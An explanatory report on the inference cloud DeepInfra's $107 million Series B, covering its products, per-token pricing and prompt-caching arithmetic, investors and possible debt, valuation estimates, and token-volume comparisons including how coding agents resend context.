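# DeepInfra's $107 million Series B and the business of running open AI models

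## What is an inference cloud, and what does DeepInfra sell?

DeepInfra is a company in Palo Alto, California, that runs AI models on its own computers and charges other businesses to use them. It calls itself an inference cloud. Nikola Borisov, Georgios Papoutsis and Yessenzhar Kanapin founded it in September 2022. According to DeepInfra's *The Final Frontier Is Inference*, their team had earlier built the servers behind the messenger app imo. On 4 May 2026, DeepInfra (2026) announced a $107 million Series B, the round in which a start-up that already has customers usually raises money to expand.

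### Training, inference and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a recipe for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model to get output from it. A developer trains each version of a model roughly once, but inference happens every time someone asks it something. In its funding announcement, DeepInfra cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference could take about two-thirds of "all compute" in 2026, which presumably means all AI compute.

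Both jobs run mostly on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. DeepInfra uses NVIDIA's GPUs. The H100 and H200 are from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 are from the newer Blackwell generation.

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and tokens are the unit of sale. In English a token averages three or four characters, or about three-quarters of a word, according to DeepInfra's *Pricing 101* (2026). The question "How much do 2,000 input and 400 output tokens cost?" comes to about 13 tokens. The count varies a little between models because each developer splits text differently.

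Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main models private. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. These are open-weight models, which companies often call open-source. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Moonshot began selling access to it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July.

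Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, according to DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026). The weights alone take up about 1,400 gigabytes, and a B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. A business that wants to run Kimi K3 itself therefore needs a server full of expensive GPUs, people who know how to run it, and enough traffic to keep it busy. Most businesses have none of these. An inference cloud buys the GPUs, loads the models, and lets many customers share them over the internet.

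### What happens to one request

The customer's program sends requests to DeepInfra through an API, an agreed format for communication between programs. Each request contains the name of a model, the input text, and optional settings, such as how much randomness to allow. A secret key sent with the request identifies the account to charge.

DeepInfra's software converts the text to tokens and sends them to a group of GPUs that already have the model loaded. The work then has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPUs can work on many of them at once. For each token, the model calculates intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The GPUs store these in memory in the KV cache.

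The second phase, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 sequential passes through the model. Without the KV cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire prompt for every token.

The cache's memory use depends heavily on the model's design. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model released in September 2026, DeepInfra repeats DeepSeek's figure of 890 bytes per token, or about 9 megabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. DeepSeek says this is a 437-fold reduction since its first model, which implies that the same prompt once took nearly 4 gigabytes. The new model is also designed to use only 8 billion parameters per token in prefill, against 16 billion in decode, so reading a token takes less computation than writing one.

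A completed reply includes a usage record along with the text. In one of DeepInfra's examples, a 15-token greeting gets a 16-token answer at an estimated cost of $0.0000268, less than three thousandths of a cent.

The model does not retain earlier messages, so the customer's program has to send the full history with each new one, as DeepInfra's instructions explain. All of it counts as input, as do standing instructions, reference documents and descriptions of tools, which also have to be resent. Agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many successive calls, resend the most. A coding agent typically resends everything so far to add a few new lines, according to Cloudflare's *Prompt caching*.

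With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache for a while after a request ends. If the next prompt opens with the same text, the model skips prefill for that part. The match has to start at the beginning because each token's stored results depend on everything before it. Any change means recomputing everything from that point on, so a new timestamp at the top of the prompt makes the cache almost useless. According to DeepInfra's *Prompt Caching*, caching is automatic on supported models, accounts never share caches, and entries expire after a period of inactivity.

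### Working out the bill

DeepInfra charges separate rates for ordinary input, cached input and output, each per million tokens. The cost of a request is

(ordinary input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because it has no promotional discount to complicate the calculation. On 17 November 2026, DeepInfra charged $2.85 for input, $0.285 for cached input and $14.25 for output. The table shows the bill for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, perhaps 7,500 words, and an answer of 500 tokens, first with nothing cached and then with 9,000 of the prompt's tokens cached.

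| | Nothing cached | 9,000 tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 10,000 tokens: $0.02850 | 1,000 tokens: $0.00285 |
| Cached input | none | 9,000 tokens: $0.00257 |
| Output | 500 tokens: $0.00713 | 500 tokens: $0.00713 |
| Total | $0.0356 | $0.0125 |

Caching cuts the bill by 65%, from about three and a half cents to one and a quarter. It also raises output's share of the bill from a fifth to more than half.

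A single question costs too little to matter, but DeepInfra says an agent can make 50 to 100 or more calls on one task. Fifty calls of this size would cost $1.78 without caching and about $0.65 if every call after the first hit the cache.

The bill can be higher if Kimi K3 reasons at length before it answers, because DeepInfra charges for that reasoning as output. If the model generated 3,000 reasoning tokens before its 500-token answer, they would add 4.3 cents, more than the whole uncached bill. Customers can turn the reasoning down or off, though this presumably lowers quality somewhat.

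Automatic caching also doesn't guarantee that the stored text will still be there. For customers who want that guarantee, DeepInfra's *Prompt Cache Retention* describes a paid version that keeps the opening of a prompt for five minutes or an hour. Storing text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour, and DeepInfra rounds the stored part down to whole blocks. On Kimi K3 a block is 1,536 tokens, so a 9,000-token opening fills five blocks and only 7,680 tokens get the discount. With the five-minute window, the first request in the example rises to 4.1 cents and each later one falls to 1.6 cents. Compared with no caching, the five-minute window saves money after one reuse and the one-hour window after two.

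Discounts on cached text used to be much smaller. In January 2026 DeepInfra tested an older Kimi model with a prompt of about 8,500 tokens. Nearly all of the prompt was cached on the second call, which saved just over 20%. The discount on Kimi K3's cached input is 90%.

The choice of model matters more than any of this. On 24 November 2026, DeepInfra listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.20 for input and $0.60 for output, before a 30% promotion. The same uncached request would cost about a quarter of a cent, one-fifteenth of the Kimi K3 price. These prices change quickly; in September, the same model cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output.

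### Four products

*DeepInfra*, by the research firm Sacra, divides the business into four layers, which differ mainly in how much of a GPU the customer commits to and for how long. DeepInfra's own pages support this division.

DeepInfra's main product is access to shared models, including the one in the worked bill above. Many customers' requests run on the same GPUs, customers don't sign a contract, and an account can have up to 200 requests running at once. In early December 2026, DeepInfra's homepage offered more than 200 models. Some generate images, which DeepInfra charges for by the picture, and others recognize speech, which it charges for by the minute of audio. For many of the language models, customers can pay 1.5 times the base price to go ahead of ordinary traffic, or 0.8 times to wait for spare capacity, though Kimi K3 has neither option. The catalogue also includes Anthropic's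 Claude and Google's Gemini, whose weights aren't published, so DeepInfra is presumably reselling access to those models.

A private deployment runs a model on GPUs reserved for one customer. The customer might have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own data), or might need response times that don't depend on other people's traffic. The customer picks a GPU type and a minimum and maximum number of copies, and DeepInfra's software adds or removes copies as demand changes. DeepInfra's *Custom LLMs* says the customer pays for GPU time "regardless of traffic", and warns that people forget to switch the GPUs off. Two H100s left running over a 64-hour weekend would cost $371 at the November rate. The same guide sets a default limit of four GPUs per user. Four B300s have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3, so a customer who wanted a private deployment of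 that model would have to ask for an exception.

Spheron, which also rents out GPUs, recorded these hourly prices on 17 August in *DeepInfra Pricing 2026* (2026). On 24 November, DeepInfra's price page showed them 20% to 67% higher.

| GPU | August 2026, per hour | November 2026, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.89 | $1.49 |
| H100 | $2.20 | $2.90 |
| H200 | $2.69 | $3.49 |
| B200 | $3.69 | $4.89 |
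| B300 | $4.89 | $5.89 |

An hour on one H100 costs $2.90, which would also buy 29 million input tokens on the shared version of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta. A private deployment needs a lot of steady use before it costs less than the shared version.

The third product is a rented machine, without a model. The customer logs in to a computer with one or more B200s and installs whatever it likes to train a model, fine-tune one or run its own inference software. Shutting the machine down for good stops the charges and, according to DeepInfra's *GPU Instances*, erases everything stored on it. DeepInfra's *Quick GPU Setup* listed a price of $2.49 per B200 per hour in March 2026, but that figure may well be out of date because the other hourly rates have risen since then.

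DeepInfra also rents out bare machines. In *DeepInfra*, their entry on the company in a SemiAnalysis rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel suspected that it does this because demand for inference is uneven and it wants someone to use its spare GPUs. They counted its B200s among the cheapest on the market, but rated the service "Underperforming" and wanted it to fix problems such as its security attestation.

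A DeepCluster customer buys between 256 and 5,000 B300s outright. DeepInfra designs the cluster, negotiates with server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, installs the machines in a data centre, and operates them for three or five years. The customer keeps the equipment at the end of the term. In May 2026 DeepInfra's *DeepCluster* listed $2.99 per GPU-hour on a three-year term and $1.98 on a five-year term, covering hardware, data centre, power and DeepInfra's management fee. The homepage still showed the five-year price in December.

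Although the price is quoted by the hour, the customer pays for every hour of the term, whether or not it uses the GPUs. For the smallest cluster, the total is about $20 million over three years or $22 million over five. Whether that is a good deal depends on how much the customer uses the GPUs and what they are worth at the end of the term.

Since the funding round, DeepInfra has also begun selling two smaller products for people who build agents. One is an isolated machine where an agent can run the code it writes, starting at $0.054 an hour, and the other is a ready-made agent that DeepInfra hosts, starting at $0.018 an hour.

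### Switching in three lines

OpenAI's API became popular early. A lot of software is now written for its format, and other providers have copied it. Modular, which makes its own serving software, says in its guide *OpenAI-compatible API* that widely used open programs for serving models, such as vLLM and SGLang, support the format without extra setup.

DeepInfra also copied OpenAI's API format. A developer whose program already uses OpenAI's API only has to change the address requests go to, the secret key, and the model name. Private deployments use the same format, so a customer can also move from shared to dedicated GPUs without rewriting the program.

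Customers can leave just as easily, and it may be even easier with an open-weight model because a rival may well host the same weights. That limits how much DeepInfra can charge.

The compatibility is incomplete. DeepInfra has a second, native set of API addresses for jobs such as object detection, and code written for those will not run elsewhere unchanged. DeepInfra and OpenAI also use the same name for the setting that controls how long a cached prompt is kept, but DeepInfra's choices are five minutes and one hour, while OpenAI lists 30 minutes and 12 hours. A program that relies on such details needs some testing after switching providers.

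### Two customers

Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a model writes the story as the player goes along. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said that "the model response is the game." NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* explains that every player action triggers an inference request, so Latitude's costs rise the more people play. The game had 1.5 million monthly users in February 2026, according to DeepInfra's *Building Efficient AI Inference on NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (2026). Latitude runs large open-weight models for the game on DeepInfra, and NVIDIA reports that the cost per token for one such model fell to a quarter of its earlier level with newer chips and a more compact number format.

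Venice AI sells a chat service that competes with ChatGPT on privacy and looser content rules. It offers more than 200 open and closed models through one interface and had over 3.5 million registered users by July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). DeepInfra supplies Venice with models it would otherwise have to run itself. Venice's president, Jesse Proudman, praised DeepInfra's reliability and speed in the Series B announcement but did not name particular models or volumes. A customer that grows large enough can become its own inference provider, and two months after the announcement Venice raised money partly to buy GPUs instead of renting capacity.

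Both endorsements come from marketing material, so they are weak evidence that DeepInfra does the job better than a competitor would, though they are decent evidence of what customers use it for.

### Next to a developer's API and a general cloud

To a customer, a model developer's own API looks almost the same as DeepInfra's, with the same kind of request and the same three types of rate per million tokens. But OpenAI's API sells OpenAI's models, whereas DeepInfra offers models from many developers and trains none of the well-known ones. When a model is open-weight, its developer and DeepInfra compete directly, and the price gap can be small. DeepInfra charges 5% less than Moonshot for Kimi K3. The developer can also start selling first, as Moonshot did in the days before it was due to release the weights.

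General-purpose clouds, such as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as GPUs. In *DeepInfra Raises $107M Series B to Scale Inference Infrastructure*, Kanapin (2026) argues that these clouds were designed for a mix of bursty workloads and therefore waste money and performance when used to generate tokens continuously. This is plausible, but Kanapin is a co-founder of DeepInfra with a commercial interest in the claim, and offers no measurements to support it.

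The line between inference clouds and general clouds is blurry. Microsoft's cloud sells hosted models with a discount for cached tokens, according to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, resells Anthropic's models by the token, and the prices in its *Inference Pricing* match the developers' own. DeepInfra also rents out bare machines, as other clouds do. Sacra thinks the big clouds seldom win on the price of inference or on how quickly they add new models. Their advantage is that a large company has often already signed a contract with them, completed the security review and set up billing, and a specialist has to persuade it to repeat those steps.

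## Who put up the $107 million, and what was left undisclosed?

Senkut writes in *The most efficient ML inference platform* that DeepInfra's founders met while building the servers behind the messaging app imo. DeepInfra puts imo at 200 million monthly users and billions of messages a day, and says the experience taught the team to own its machines instead of renting them from a cloud. Passing on a short message takes far less computing than running a language model, so the skills that carry over are probably the practical ones of buying servers, placing them in data centres around the world and keeping them running.

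The founders also met their first investor, Georges Harik, through imo, an app he co-founded. He later co-led DeepInfra's Series B. Accounts differ on how much of imo the DeepInfra team built. SiliconANGLE's *Deepinfra lands $107M in funding to build out its dedicated inference cloud* (2026) credits the team with creating the app, and Kanapin's post on the Series B says the team built it. On its company page, DeepInfra takes credit only for the infrastructure and lists Georges and Ralph Harik as the app's co-founders.

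Harik was an early Google employee. NBC Bay Area's *Google at 15*, which includes an interview with him at imo, calls him the company's seventh employee and says he helped develop search advertising and Gmail and persuaded Google's founders to buy Android. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Georges Harik*, says he was one of the first ten employees and a distinguished engineer there, with a doctorate in computer science and a background in machine learning, but doesn't mention those products. SiliconANGLE's description of him as one of Google's first "cloud engineers" matches neither account. More recently, Harik co-founded humans&, an AI start-up, according to *Harnessing Intelligence with DeepInfra* (2026) by 500 Global, the venture capital firm that led the Series B with him.

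### The rounds before the Series B

DeepInfra first talked publicly about its funding in November 2023, a little over a year after it started. VentureBeat's *DeepInfra emerges from stealth* reported an $8 million seed round led by the venture capital firms A.Capital and Felicis. FinSMEs (2023) also reported the round on 10 November. DeepInfra was then selling open models such as Meta's Llama 2 to small and medium-sized businesses for $1 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. Aydin Senkut, who runs Felicis, told VentureBeat that a company with "up to a 10x cost advantage" could disrupt the market. But GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model than Llama 2, so much of the price gap came from the choice of model rather than how well DeepInfra ran it.

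The $18 million Series A followed on 22 April 2025. Kanapin (2025), in *A Milestone on Our Journey Building DeepInfra*, said Felicis and Harik led the round and called Harik "our earliest believer and advisor". Kanapin also said growth had sped up after open reasoning models like DeepSeek's arrived. According to Fenwick, DeepInfra's law firm, part of the money was for more NVIDIA hardware.

The $107 million Series B brings the total for DeepInfra's three announced rounds to $133 million. Sacra gives that total in the text of its profile but $125 million in the summary box, which evidently leaves out the seed round.

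DeepInfra also raised some earlier money that it doesn't seem to have announced. Forge's *Deep Infra stock* lists a first investment of about $678,000 in September 2022, from Harik and James Hong, a co-founder of the website HOTorNOT. Forge, which runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings in which an American company sets out its classes of shares. The valuations in the table are for the whole company, including the money just raised.

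| Date | Round | Announced | Forge's amount | Price per share | Forge's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | First investment | none | $0.7 million | $0.76 | $4.5 million |
| November 2023 | Seed | $8 million | $8.4 million | $4.21 | $48.5 million |
| April 2025 | Series A | $18 million | $18.0 million | $6.73 | $93.6 million |
| May 2026 | Series B | $107 million | $71.5 million | $12.45 | $262.9 million |

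Forge wrongly names Ivan He as DeepInfra's founder and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of its data. But its amounts for the seed and the Series A are close to the announced ones, so the $35.5 million shortfall in its Series B figure is hard to dismiss as sloppiness.

### Who the investors are

DeepInfra named ten investors in the Series B. Four had invested before, and the other six were probably new, since they don't appear in Forge's lists for the earlier rounds.

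| Investor | What it is | First invested |
|---|---|---|
| Georges Harik | Early Google engineer, co-founder of imo | September 2022 |
| Felicis | Venture capital firm | 2022, by its own account |
| A.Capital Ventures | Venture capital firm | November 2023 |
| 500 Global | Venture capital firm | 2024, by its own account |
| NVIDIA | Maker of DeepInfra's GPUs | May 2026 |
| Supermicro | Server maker | May 2026 |
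| Samsung Next | Samsung Electronics' venture arm | May 2026 |
| Peak6 | Investment firm | May 2026 |
| Crescent Cove | Investment firm that specialises in credit | May 2026 |
| Upper90 | Investment firm that lends and also buys shares | May 2026 |

Two of these dates don't fit the list of rounds. Senkut says Felicis joined the seed in 2022, but Forge first shows the firm in November 2023. 500 Global says it first invested in 2024, a year with no round, and Forge first shows it in April 2025. Investors in young companies often pay for a promise of shares, which are issued only at the next round that sets a price. That could explain both cases, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

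500 Global had $2.2 billion under management in mid-2025 and has backed more than 5,000 founders. Felicis has taken part in every announced round, according to its *DeepInfra AI*.

DeepInfra and Forge also list some smaller investors that the press release left out. The Recursive's *Why 500 Global and Nvidia Just Bet €91.5m on Deepinfra’s ‘Token Factory’* lists one of them, the Bulgarian firm BrightCap Ventures, as a Series B investor. Several of the individual investors have experience in closely related businesses. Neeraj Arora and Michael Donohue worked at WhatsApp, which had to solve the same problems as imo on a larger scale. Mitesh Agrawal was chief operating officer of Lambda, which rents out GPUs. Guillermo Rauch runs Vercel, whose customers are the kind of developers who buy from DeepInfra.

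Harik and 500 Global, who led the Series B, had already invested in DeepInfra. They had watched the company for years and presumably knew its accounts better than any newcomer could. But existing investors also gain on paper when a new round values their old shares more highly, so a price set by an outsider is usually better evidence of what a company is worth. The six newcomers accepted the terms, which is some evidence that the price was reasonable, although two of them sell hardware to companies like DeepInfra and two are lenders.

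### What the money is for

Kanapin listed three uses for the Series B: more computing capacity around the world, better tools for developers, and support for new open models and agents as they come out. The announcements don't show how much of the $107 million will go to each. Most of it will presumably go to hardware, because GPUs are expensive and DeepInfra's team page lists only 30 people.

The Recursive reported that DeepInfra planned sites in Europe and Asia, but its first site outside the United States was in Toronto. According to Converge Digest, DeepInfra announced the 1.7-megawatt facility in July 2026 and planned for it to hold more than 1,000 Blackwell GPUs. The site brought the company's data centres from eight to nine.

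DeepInfra's prices give a rough idea of how many GPUs $107 million can buy. At the three-year DeepCluster rate of $2.99 per GPU-hour, 1,000 B300s would cost about $79 million over the term, including power, space and DeepInfra's fee. DeepInfra's costs should be lower than its prices, and it doesn't have to pay for everything at the start. Even so, $107 million buys a few thousand GPUs at most, and the company will probably need more money if it keeps growing quickly.

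### Revenue had tripled, from an unknown base

In the press release of 4 May, DeepInfra said its revenue had "tripled since the beginning of 2026", a period of about four months. If the company was comparing its latest month with December 2025, revenue grew by roughly 32% a month.

DeepInfra didn't say what monthly revenue it had tripled from, which periods it was comparing, or how much of the growth came from a few large customers. A company that grew from $500,000 a month to $1.5 million would be a very different business from one that grew from $5 million to $15 million. DeepCluster makes the growth harder to interpret, because much of what its customers pay is for hardware they end up owning. If DeepInfra counts the full price of that hardware as revenue, one contract could produce a large jump without any more demand for its hosted models. It may not count it that way, or may not have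 sold any clusters by then.

The tripling appears in the press release but not in Kanapin's post of the same day, which instead cites growth in token volume since the Series A. 500 Global's essay on why it invested, published five weeks later, also gives no revenue figure for DeepInfra. It cites market-wide growth, such as a rise in business spending on inference APIs from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. That is evidence of growing demand, but a growing market also attracts competitors.

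The published figures also omit profit margins, which matter at least as much as revenue for an inference cloud. A company can triple its sales by selling tokens for less than they cost to produce. Nothing suggests that DeepInfra does this, but the figures don't rule it out.

Kanapin's post says DeepInfra hosts more than 150 open models, while the press release says more than 190. Both came out on the same day, so one probably used an old count. The press release also estimates that agents produce "nearly 30%" of weekly token volume. The Recursive kept that wording, but SiliconANGLE reported more than 30%. The difference is small and the number is an estimate, so "about 30%" is a fair reading.

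### What was the company worth?

DeepInfra published no valuation and Sacra's profile doesn't give one, which leaves Forge's estimate of about $263 million. Subtracting the $71.5 million of new money values the company at about $191 million just before the round. On those figures, the new investors bought 27% of the company.

The price per share rose by 85% between the Series A and the Series B. That is a good return for one year, but it looks modest for a company that had just tripled its revenue in four months and reported a 25-fold rise in token volume since the Series A. One possible reason is that prices per token fell so far that revenue grew much more slowly than volume. The investors may also have worried about the cost of GPUs, or settled the price before most of the growth in 2026. Or Forge's estimate may be too low.

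The missing $35.5 million also affects the valuation. If DeepInfra raised it by selling more shares at the same price, the company would be worth about $298 million after the round. If it was a loan, the $263 million valuation could still be correct.

Forge also lists the rights attached to the shares, which look standard. If the company is sold, investors in each round can either take back what they paid or convert to ordinary shares and take a portion of the price. All the rounds rank equally. Going by Forge's total of $98.6 million, a sale for less than that would give everything to the investors and leave nothing for the founders' and employees' ordinary shares. Any lenders would be paid first.

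### Was some of it debt?

Companies that buy GPUs often borrow part of the cost, because the GPUs can serve as security for the loan. Borrowing lets the founders keep more of the company. But the repayments are due even when the GPUs sit unused, and if the company misses them, the lender may be able to take the hardware. So $107 million in shares would leave DeepInfra safer than $71.5 million in shares and $35.5 million in loans.

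Two of the investors make loans of this kind. One is Upper90, which led a credit facility of about $225 million for another AI cloud company, Crusoe, to buy NVIDIA GPUs and related equipment (Crusoe, 2025). Upper90 calls itself "an asset-backed private credit firm" in the announcement, and it had lent Crusoe money for equipment as early as 2019. It also buys shares. Sacra's *Seamless co-founder Jason Finger, the 1st check into Thrasio and Clearbanc*, which introduces an interview with Upper90's chairman, describes a hybrid firm that had recently raised a $55 million equity fund.

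Crescent Cove also leans towards lending. Four days before DeepInfra's announcement, Crescent Cove's *Fund IV was supported by a diverse base of institutional investors* (2026) reported that the firm had closed a fund of more than $446 million. Its founder, Jun Hong Heng, spoke of a "disciplined approach to growth credit", and the firm counts AI infrastructure among its areas.

Neither firm appears to have said publicly what form its money for DeepInfra took. Forge lists both among the investors in the Series B shares, but it may have copied the names from the press release. Fenwick titled its 2025 notice "Series A Funding" and its 2026 notice "$107M Financing". Lawyers use "financing" both for a plain sale of shares and for a mixture of shares and loans, so the 2026 title fits either.

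It is plausible that some of the $107 million was debt, because the list includes two lenders and there is a $35.5 million gap in the share count. This is only a guess, since DeepInfra could have produced the same gap by selling a second batch of shares after the filing that Forge used.

### When the supplier is also an investor

NVIDIA and Supermicro both put money into a company that will spend much of it on hardware like theirs.

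The objection to such deals is that the supplier is paying for its own sales. If a chip maker invests $10 million in a start-up, and the start-up spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 million to make, the chip maker has in effect paid $3 million for a $10 million stake, and can also report $10 million in sales. Across an industry, such deals could make demand for chips look stronger than it is. In a slump, chip makers would lose sales and also be left with worthless shares in their customers.

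That arithmetic only works if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When GPUs are scarce, the chip maker could have sold the same ones to someone else for $10 million, so the stake cost it $10 million. Kanapin described GPUs as "difficult to acquire" in 2025. DeepInfra was also buying NVIDIA's chips before NVIDIA invested. When it announced the Series A, it had just received a large shipment of Blackwells and had ordered more. It would very likely have kept buying them with money from other sources.

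The amounts are also tiny for NVIDIA, which sells well over $100 billion of products a year. The entire Series B would be about 0.1% of that, and NVIDIA supplied only an undisclosed part of the round. One small stake can't do much to inflate NVIDIA's results, although many such stakes might.

A more sympathetic reading is that these investments help a customer secure its supply. DeepInfra says it works with NVIDIA to deploy new generations of GPUs early, and as a shareholder, NVIDIA has an extra reason to keep the company supplied. The 2025 shipment shows DeepInfra could get new chips without that help, so the benefit may be modest. Neither company has said the investment came with a promise to deliver GPUs or buy them.

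The relationship matters more to DeepInfra than to NVIDIA. An inference cloud benefits from being free to switch to chips from NVIDIA's competitors when those get cheaper, and that may be slightly harder with NVIDIA among its owners. The investment also affects how much weight to give NVIDIA's praise. NVIDIA published the figures on how much Latitude saved by using DeepInfra. It already profited when DeepInfra bought more GPUs, and as an investor it now also profits if DeepInfra does well.

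## What does "nearly five trillion tokens a week" measure?

DeepInfra doesn't publish its revenue, so outsiders mostly have to judge its size by the number of tokens it handles. In its Series B announcement, DeepInfra put this at nearly five trillion a week. That is about 8.3 million tokens, or roughly six million words, every second. Over a year it would come to about 260 trillion.

DeepInfra didn't explain which tokens it counts. The total could include ordinary input, cached input and output, or leave out cached input. It probably includes all three, since a company advertising its size has little reason to pick the smaller number. The choice affects any estimate of what DeepInfra earns, because the three kinds of token sell for very different prices. On Kimi K3, an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token.

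It's also unclear whether the total includes private deployments, or closed models such as Claude, which probably don't run on DeepInfra's own GPUs.

### Growth since the seed round

DeepInfra's token volume grew 25-fold between the Series A and the Series B, according to AI Tech Connect, a technology website. That implies about 200 billion tokens a week in April 2025. That month, Kanapin wrote that "processing volume" had grown more than 8,000-fold since the seed stage. If Kanapin meant tokens, DeepInfra was processing at most 25 million a week then, or about 41 a second.

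At the $1 per million tokens that DeepInfra charged for Llama 2 in November 2023, its initial volume of 25 million tokens a week would have earned only $25. The 8,000-fold growth mainly shows that the service had barely opened when the count began. The 25-fold growth is more impressive because DeepInfra already had substantial traffic by April 2025.

Judging by the announcement dates, volume doubled about every six weeks between the seed round and the Series A, and about every twelve weeks between the Series A and the Series B. These are estimates from round numbers, and the first also depends on what Kanapin meant by the seed stage. If the count started in spring 2023, volume doubled closer to every eight weeks in that first period. Growth has slowed under either estimate, as it nearly always does after such a small start, but doubling every twelve weeks is still very fast.

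### Comparisons with other companies

OpenRouter gives developers one API for many companies' models and passes each request to a provider that runs the model they want. OpenRouter (2026) announced on 28 May that its weekly volume had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months. Fireworks, an inference cloud that competes with DeepInfra, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to its *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, published in July. OpenRelay, a smaller, five-month-old start-up that spreads requests over several makes of chip, handled more than 5 trillion tokens in a month, according to Nexithon Technologies' *OpenRelay's $10M seed* (2026).

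The only comparisons with the large clouds are rough ones from Menlo Ventures, an OpenRouter investor, in *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*. Menlo Ventures put OpenRouter at about 1.5 quadrillion (1,500 trillion) tokens a year. It guessed that this was 15% to 30% of Google's volume and probably more than half that of Azure Foundry, the part of Microsoft's cloud that sells hosted models. The table converts all figures to tokens per week.

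| Company | Date | Volume as given | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRelay | November 2026 | over 5 trillion a month | about 1.2 trillion |
| DeepInfra | May 2026 | nearly 5 trillion a week | nearly 5 trillion |
| OpenRouter | May 2026 | 25 trillion a week | 25 trillion |
| Azure Foundry | May 2026 | under 3 quadrillion a year, from Menlo Ventures' guess | under 58 trillion |
| Google | May 2026 | 5 to 10 quadrillion a year, from Menlo Ventures' guess | 96 to 192 trillion |
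| Fireworks | July 2026 | over 40 trillion a day | over 280 trillion |

DeepInfra handled about a fifth as many tokens as OpenRouter and less than a fiftieth as many as Fireworks. But none of these totals separates input, cached input and output, so the companies may be counting different things. The table also shows Fireworks processing more tokens than Google, which is hard to believe. Menlo Ventures' guess may be far too low, or may cover only the models that Google sells to developers. And OpenRouter's total overlaps with other companies' totals, since the provider that runs a model can count the same tokens.

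The growth rates are a little easier to compare, as long as each company's counting method stays the same. OpenRouter's volume doubled about every eleven weeks over those six months, very close to DeepInfra's pace. 500 Global cites a fivefold increase in a year for Azure, over an earlier period. So DeepInfra grew faster than Azure, from a much smaller base, and about as fast as OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. That suggests much of DeepInfra's growth came from rising demand for AI in general.

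### Why agents use so many tokens

Some of that demand comes from agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots because they resend the whole history of the task with every call.

Suppose the first call contains c tokens, for the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the task itself. Each later call adds d tokens, for the model's last answer and whatever the tool returned. The second call then has c + d tokens of input, the third has c + 2d, and so on. Over n calls, the total input is

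nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so it dominates in long tasks.

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to complete a task, starting with 10,000 input tokens and adding 1,000 on each later call. Because each call resends the earlier text, the original 10,000 tokens account for 500,000 input tokens and the additions account for 1,225,000, which makes 1.725 million in total. Only 59,000 of these are new text (the original 10,000 plus 49 additions of 1,000). The other 97% is repetition and could come from a cache.

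| Calls | Total input tokens | New text | Could come from a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 145,000 | 19,000 | 87% |
| 50 | 1,725,000 | 59,000 | 97% |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | 109,000 | 98% |

Going from 50 calls to 100 less than doubles the amount of new text but multiplies the token count by almost three and a half. A provider whose customers switch from short tasks to long ones can therefore report a large rise in tokens even though the amount of new text has grown much less.

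At Kimi K3's prices, the input for the 50-call task would cost $4.92 without caching and $0.64 with a perfect cache. Three-quarters of that $0.64 would be for re-reading old text, because repeated tokens far outnumber new ones, even though each is a tenth of the price.

The formula assumes that the history only grows, but many agents summarise it when it nears the longest prompt the model can take, and continue from the summary. The formula also assumes that every repeated token is still in the cache when the agent needs it.

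### How much input really comes from a cache?

The largest of the recent studies, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), uses logs that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keep on their users' computers. The logs cover the everyday work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, with 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 calls to a model. The input was 54.9 billion tokens, 95.7% of which came from a cache. The output was 187 million tokens, about 0.3% of the total.

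That is close to the 97% in the worked example, but the calls were much bigger. In the median call, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. The history also grew faster than in the example, by roughly 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per call when it grew. Summarising happened in only about a tenth of sessions.

The 95.7% could have been higher, because only about 1% of the input was text that the model hadn't already seen in the same session. Most of the remaining misses were old text that the provider had deleted from its cache and had to process again, usually because the developer had stopped to read or think. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a call directly followed a tool's result, but 84.4% when it followed a message from the developer.

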